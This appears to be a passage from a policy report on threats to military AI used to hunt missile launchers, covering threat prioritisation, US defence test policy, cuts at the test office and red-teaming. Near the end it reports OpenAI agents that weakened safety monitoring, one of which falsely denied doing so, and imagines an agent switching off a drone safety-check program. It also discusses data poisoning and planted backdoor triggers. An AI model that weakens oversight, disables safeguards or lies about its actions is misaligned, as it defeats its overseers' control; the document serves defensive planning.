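A planner can start by listing the jobs the headquarters' AI does and asking which ones an enemy would be likely to attack. Kunertova thinks an enemy is comparatively unlikely to attack the AI NATO uses to predict when equipment will fail. The launcher hunt is a much likelier target, so it deserves most of the planner's time.

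### From threats to decisions

Suppose, using invented figures, that the headquarters would strike 100 launchers next month if nothing went wrong. The planner estimates how likely each kind of threat is and how much it would reduce that number, and makes someone responsible for each threat.

| Threat | Chance next month | Strikes lost if it happens | Average loss | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguises that fool the model | 50% | 30 | 15 | Head of the model team |
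| Jamming of the radio link | 80% | 10 | 8 | Chief signaller |
| Faster launches planned by the enemy's AI | 20% | 40 | 8 | Operations officer |

Disguises cause the largest average loss, but the planner also needs to know how much of the loss each remedy would prevent. If ten extra people could retrain the model fast enough to prevent a third of the loss from disguises, they would save five strikes, or half a strike per person. If two people running a second radio link could prevent half the loss from jamming, they would save four strikes, or two per person. The planner should therefore add the radio link first, even though jamming causes a smaller average loss.

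The likelihoods are guesses, but this decision doesn't depend on their exact values. If the chance of disguises were anywhere between 20% and 80%, retraining would save between 0.2 and 0.8 strikes per person, and the link would still be the better use of people. The planner should not simply add up the average losses, because an enemy that jams and deceives at the same time can do more harm than their sum.

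An owner needs the authority to act. The chief signaller, for example, should be able to switch the drones to their own models without waiting for the commander. One officer should also see all the owners' reports, because several small faults may be part of one attack.

The right fallback mode depends on the threat. Drones can rely on their own models when they lose a link, but the fallback for deception is to have people check the pictures or to use a different type of sensor. No fallback mode makes a slow headquarters faster, so against a quicker opponent the operations officer needs a different plan, such as moving guns closer to likely launch sites in advance.

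Owners should also decide beforehand when to switch from relying on the model to checking pictures by hand. Each week, the staff could cover ten mock launchers with the enemy's latest camouflage netting, photograph them, and run the pictures through the model. If the model normally recognises 90% of the launchers, and the staff switch whenever it recognises six or fewer of the ten, they will have a false alarm about once every year and a half. If new netting cut the model's recognition rate to 45%, the test would reveal the drop in about nine weeks out of ten.

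Rehearsal makes the fallback more useful by shortening the time staff need to switch to it. If jamming lasts an hour, cutting the changeover from 50 minutes to ten gives them 50 minutes of work on the fallback instead of ten.

### What American test policy requires

Manual 5000.101, which the Department of Defense issued in December 2024, requires survivability tests of AI-enabled systems to include data poisoning, evasion, extraction and "interrogation" (questioning a model to obtain information). Its glossary defines extraction as retrieving information from data with AI, which is an ordinary use of AI rather than an attack on it. The context suggests that testers should also try to copy the model or its secrets, but a contractor could follow only the glossary's definition.

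The manual also tells testers to keep a set of test data that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data. Such a set could expose the painted-star trick if it included launchers without the star. Testers must also consider what happens when engineers compress a model to fit another computer, a step that attackers can use to trigger a hidden fault.

No set of test pictures can rule out a backdoor. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of their study for the Air Force, says that testing every possible trigger is intractable. Even if testers could try a million painted marks, an attacker could combine any two, which gives about 500 billion pairs. The chapter suggests that testers instead set off a simulated backdoor and check whether the model's monitoring software detects it.

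The manual does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It is to be updated when test procedures for them mature. For now, the manual requires poisoning tests for the model that recognises launchers but not for the assistant that ranks them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, also leaves the emerging problems of generative AI to later editions. According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output and developers keep changing the system.

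The exclusion may not last. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which wrote the manual, said in March 2026 that it would overhaul its test policy and manuals.

A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), covers military systems with or without AI. "Full spectrum" means that testers consider physical weapons, cyberattacks, jamming, directed energy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and AI-based threats. Trained operators and cyber defenders take part in the tests, which examine whether the system and its crew can prevent an attack, limit the damage and recover. The manual also calls for tests against combined attacks, so on paper the policy covers much of what an enemy might do to the launcher hunt.

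DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* says that simulations need improvement before they can represent one attack following another, and that developers must build cyberattack and jamming into the simulations they are preparing for long-range strikes.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives survivability test results for all kinds of systems and doesn't separate those that use AI. Six of the 12 systems assessed in fiscal 2025 were survivable, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. If the underlying rate were still 30%, six or more of 12 systems would pass about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of improvement. Most of the failures came from cyber vulnerabilities, but testers tried cyberattacks more often than jamming and other non-physical threats, so they had more chances to find those vulnerabilities.

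### The test office since 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and drop any work that was redundant or that the law did not require. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). According to its tables, DOT&E's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 in May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Senator Warren's office (2026) cites the same audit in a letter criticising the cuts, but gives the starting figure as 126.

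The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Based on GAO's tables, there were about three programmes per position before the cuts and 3.8 in January 2026. The average workload rose much less than the staff cuts suggest, mainly because the office oversaw fewer programmes. The loss of expertise may matter more. Staff told GAO that they had to take on programmes in fields they did not know well, and a halted contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The cyber assessment programme fared better than most, with nine of its ten positions back by January.

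The order that set out the changes estimated that they would save more than $300 million a year, and GAO found that they streamlined some processes. There is also a military argument for less testing, because an opponent that fields new models sooner may gain overmatch. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, notes that the department's January 2026 AI strategy prioritizes speed. But skipping a poisoning test to field a model sooner lowers the risk of overmatch while raising the risk of fielding a poisoned model.

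Programmes on fast acquisition routes get little independent attention. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E's watch list included just 15 programmes from the "middle tier of acquisition", a streamlined route for fielding new equipment. That is about one in seven of the roughly 110 programmes that Senator Warren's office counts on the route. Some DOT&E staff told GAO that the armed services could use the route to avoid certain tests.

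GAO had already asked for better test policy in December 2025, including earlier involvement of testers. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. Senator Warren's office says the department had addressed none of them by August 2026. Congress has required the department to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties.

The results have also become harder for outsiders to follow. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that DOT&E removed all its public reports from its website. Without them, the public is less likely to find out whether AI-enabled systems are tested against the attacks that the manual requires.

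### Red teams that test separate parts

A cyber red team tries to break into networks. An AI red team usually tries to fool a copy of the model in a laboratory, while an opposing force on a training ground moves real vehicles against a whole unit. These jobs need different skills and permissions. A team that knows how to poison training data may have no authority to enter the server that holds it. DOT&E reports that cyber testers were not allowed to enter some networks, and lists this as one of the limitations of recent tests.

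Separate tests can each miss the same attack. In the launcher hunt, the AI team might find that 200 mislabelled pictures would plant a backdoor that works 90% of the time, but put the overall risk at 0.9% because it assumes an enemy has only a 1% chance of inserting them. The cyber team might find that an enemy has a 50% chance of getting into the picture store, but call this minor because the pictures are not secret. Combining the two findings gives a risk of 45%, 50 times the AI team's estimate. The opposing force would have no reason to paint squares on its trucks, because nobody would have told it about the backdoor.

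A merged team could try the whole sequence. The National Academies expect a very close relationship between red teams and formal testers, and recommend research on two scenarios. In one, the enemy stays outside the network and relies on camouflage and deception. In the other, it breaks in and then attacks the AI, which calls for both cyber and AI specialists.

DARPA's SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) programme aims to build an AI red team that can assess battlefield systems under operational conditions. Testing under those conditions would address the weakness of laboratory tests, but the team would also need the access that a cyber team has and people who are good at hiding from a camera, like the Marines in the Squad X trial.

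Merging the three teams' tests also has drawbacks. DOT&E says it needs more trained cyber red teams, and that they need more expertise in AI, so there are too few specialists to put in every team. If a system fails a joint test, developers may not know which part to fix. And if each team has ten attacks, testing them separately takes 30 tests, while testing every combination of one attack from each team takes 1,000. A sensible compromise is to keep most tests separate, share the results, and run a joint test wherever one team's finding contradicts another team's assumption.

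### Testing for overmatch

A component test cannot reveal overmatch, so the requirement has to be set relative to the opponent, such as striking launchers before they move away. The unit then has to try this against an opposing force that has its own AI, wants to win and can change its methods between rounds. That force could use the best open-weight Chinese models.

No single office is clearly responsible for this job. DOT&E judges weapons programmes, commanders run exercises, and intelligence staffs estimate what an opponent can do. DOT&E says it has taken a leading role in coordinating assessments of kill chains that involve several armed services. This is probably the closest its work comes to testing for overmatch.

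It also reports that it lacks realistic opponents for its tests. It wants more aircraft that can imitate a peer's fighters, with modern radars and jammers, and notes that the Army has no fighters to play the enemy in air-defence tests. Peer rivals are developing weapons faster than the United States can build validated, detailed models of them. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated.

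Simulations matter because live exercises are too few to detect a small advantage. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 200 mock battles to distinguish a side that wins 60% of the time from one that wins half. At one exercise a month, that would take more than 16 years, and both sides' AI would change many times. Ten exercises can still reveal a large gap, because a side as good as its opponent would have only about a 1% chance of losing nine or more.

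### Other ways to divide the threats

The National Academies use one broad category, "AI corruption", for any deliberate or unintentional manipulation of an AI-enabled system's data, hardware or software that leads to missing or wrong results, stops people using the system or exposes hidden information. Its causes include a destroyed sensor, heavy rain and a hardware fault. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, is narrower. It sets out the steps of an attack, from studying the target to causing harm, so engineers can check whether they have a defence at each one.

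| Event | Three kinds of threat | National Academies | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disguised truck fools the model | Attack on the AI itself | Included | Included |
| A missile destroys the computers | Target systems analysis | Included | Left out |
| The enemy's AI plans faster launches | Peer overmatch | Left out | Left out |
| Fog hides a launcher from the camera | Left out | Included | Left out |

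The broad category suits a tester, who has to find out whether the system still works, whatever the cause. It is less useful to a commander, who needs to know the cause to decide whether to send for an engineer or an air-defence battery. Only the threefold division makes clear to planners that their side can lose to an opponent with better AI even if nobody has corrupted their own system.

The division's main weakness is how it treats ordinary cyberattacks. The National Academies write that these "frequently dominate" the newer kinds of AI corruption. They also find that much published research assumes an attacker with unimpeded access to the model, which is unlikely against a well-protected Air Force system, although an attack developed on another model may still work. Because hacking can fall under two of the three kinds of threat, a planner who appoints one owner for each kind could end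 up with two people who each think the other is protecting the network. The planner should name the cyber team in both parts of the plan.

Kunertova, writing for the Atlantic Council, argues that military AI does not create fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. The consequences do change, because an attack on the data, models or computers can affect how well a whole alliance sees and decides. The experts she consulted in interviews and a workshop thought the most likely enemy actions were blinding sensors, spreading misinformation to confuse models, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. All four methods are familiar, though the list reflects opinions rather than a count of attacks.

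The argument is mostly right about how attackers get in. It is less convincing about evasion, since painting a truck needs no network access and is more like camouflage than hacking. A backdoor in a model is also harder to remove than malicious software, so repairs can differ too. Existing cyber and camouflage specialists can therefore do much of the work, but they need help from people who understand how models learn.

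### What the three kinds leave out

All three kinds of threat assume an opponent, but an AI-enabled system can fail without one. The National Academies give the example of a model that will be inaccurate in below-freezing weather because its training data included none. A unit that moves north in November with such a model could lose as many detections to the cold as to a clever disguise. The division also omits accidents, such as a cut cable or a faulty update, and disputes with suppliers, like the one that left the Pentagon without Claude.

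Insiders fit only partly into this division. A labeller who works for the enemy attacks the AI itself, and a technician who sabotages a generator attacks what the AI depends on. Vetting staff and requiring two people to approve a change protect against both, but a planner who thinks only about disguises, missiles and faster opponents may overlook these measures. A careless employee can do the same damage.

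AI agents can also take harmful actions that neither their users nor an enemy wanted. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. That month the company also described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

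These were a company's own agents, but a military headquarters could face a similar problem. An agent ordered to keep as many drones flying as possible might switch off a program that grounds drones for safety checks. Staff would see that the safeguard had been disabled and might spend days looking for an intruder. Strict limits on what the agent can change would help, as they would against prompt injection.

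Responsibility for these failures is also unsettled at the Pentagon. Its AI office oversees "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that only three of the ten authorised positions for this work were filled in February 2026. The department counted 378 uses of AI at the time, according to GAO. The armed services and agencies do much of this work themselves, but GAO still recommended that the AI office define roles and responsibilities for the forum where officials discuss such problems, and decide how often it meets.

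A supporter of the division can reply that a list of threats need not include every risk. Threats differ from hazards such as weather because an enemy adapts to the defences. A headquarters that trains its model on winter pictures has largely dealt with snow, but if it trains the model on the enemy's latest camouflage netting, it can expect the enemy to change the netting. Keeping the lists separate also stops planners from burying the enemy's most likely actions among hundreds of possible faults.

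That is a good reason to keep two lists, as long as somebody compares them. Suppose the model finds 75% of launchers in clear weather and 30% in fog, and one morning in ten is foggy. If the enemy ignores the weather, the model finds about 70% on average, so fog looks like a minor problem. But an enemy that reads the forecast can send its launchers out only in fog, and the model will then find only 30% of them.
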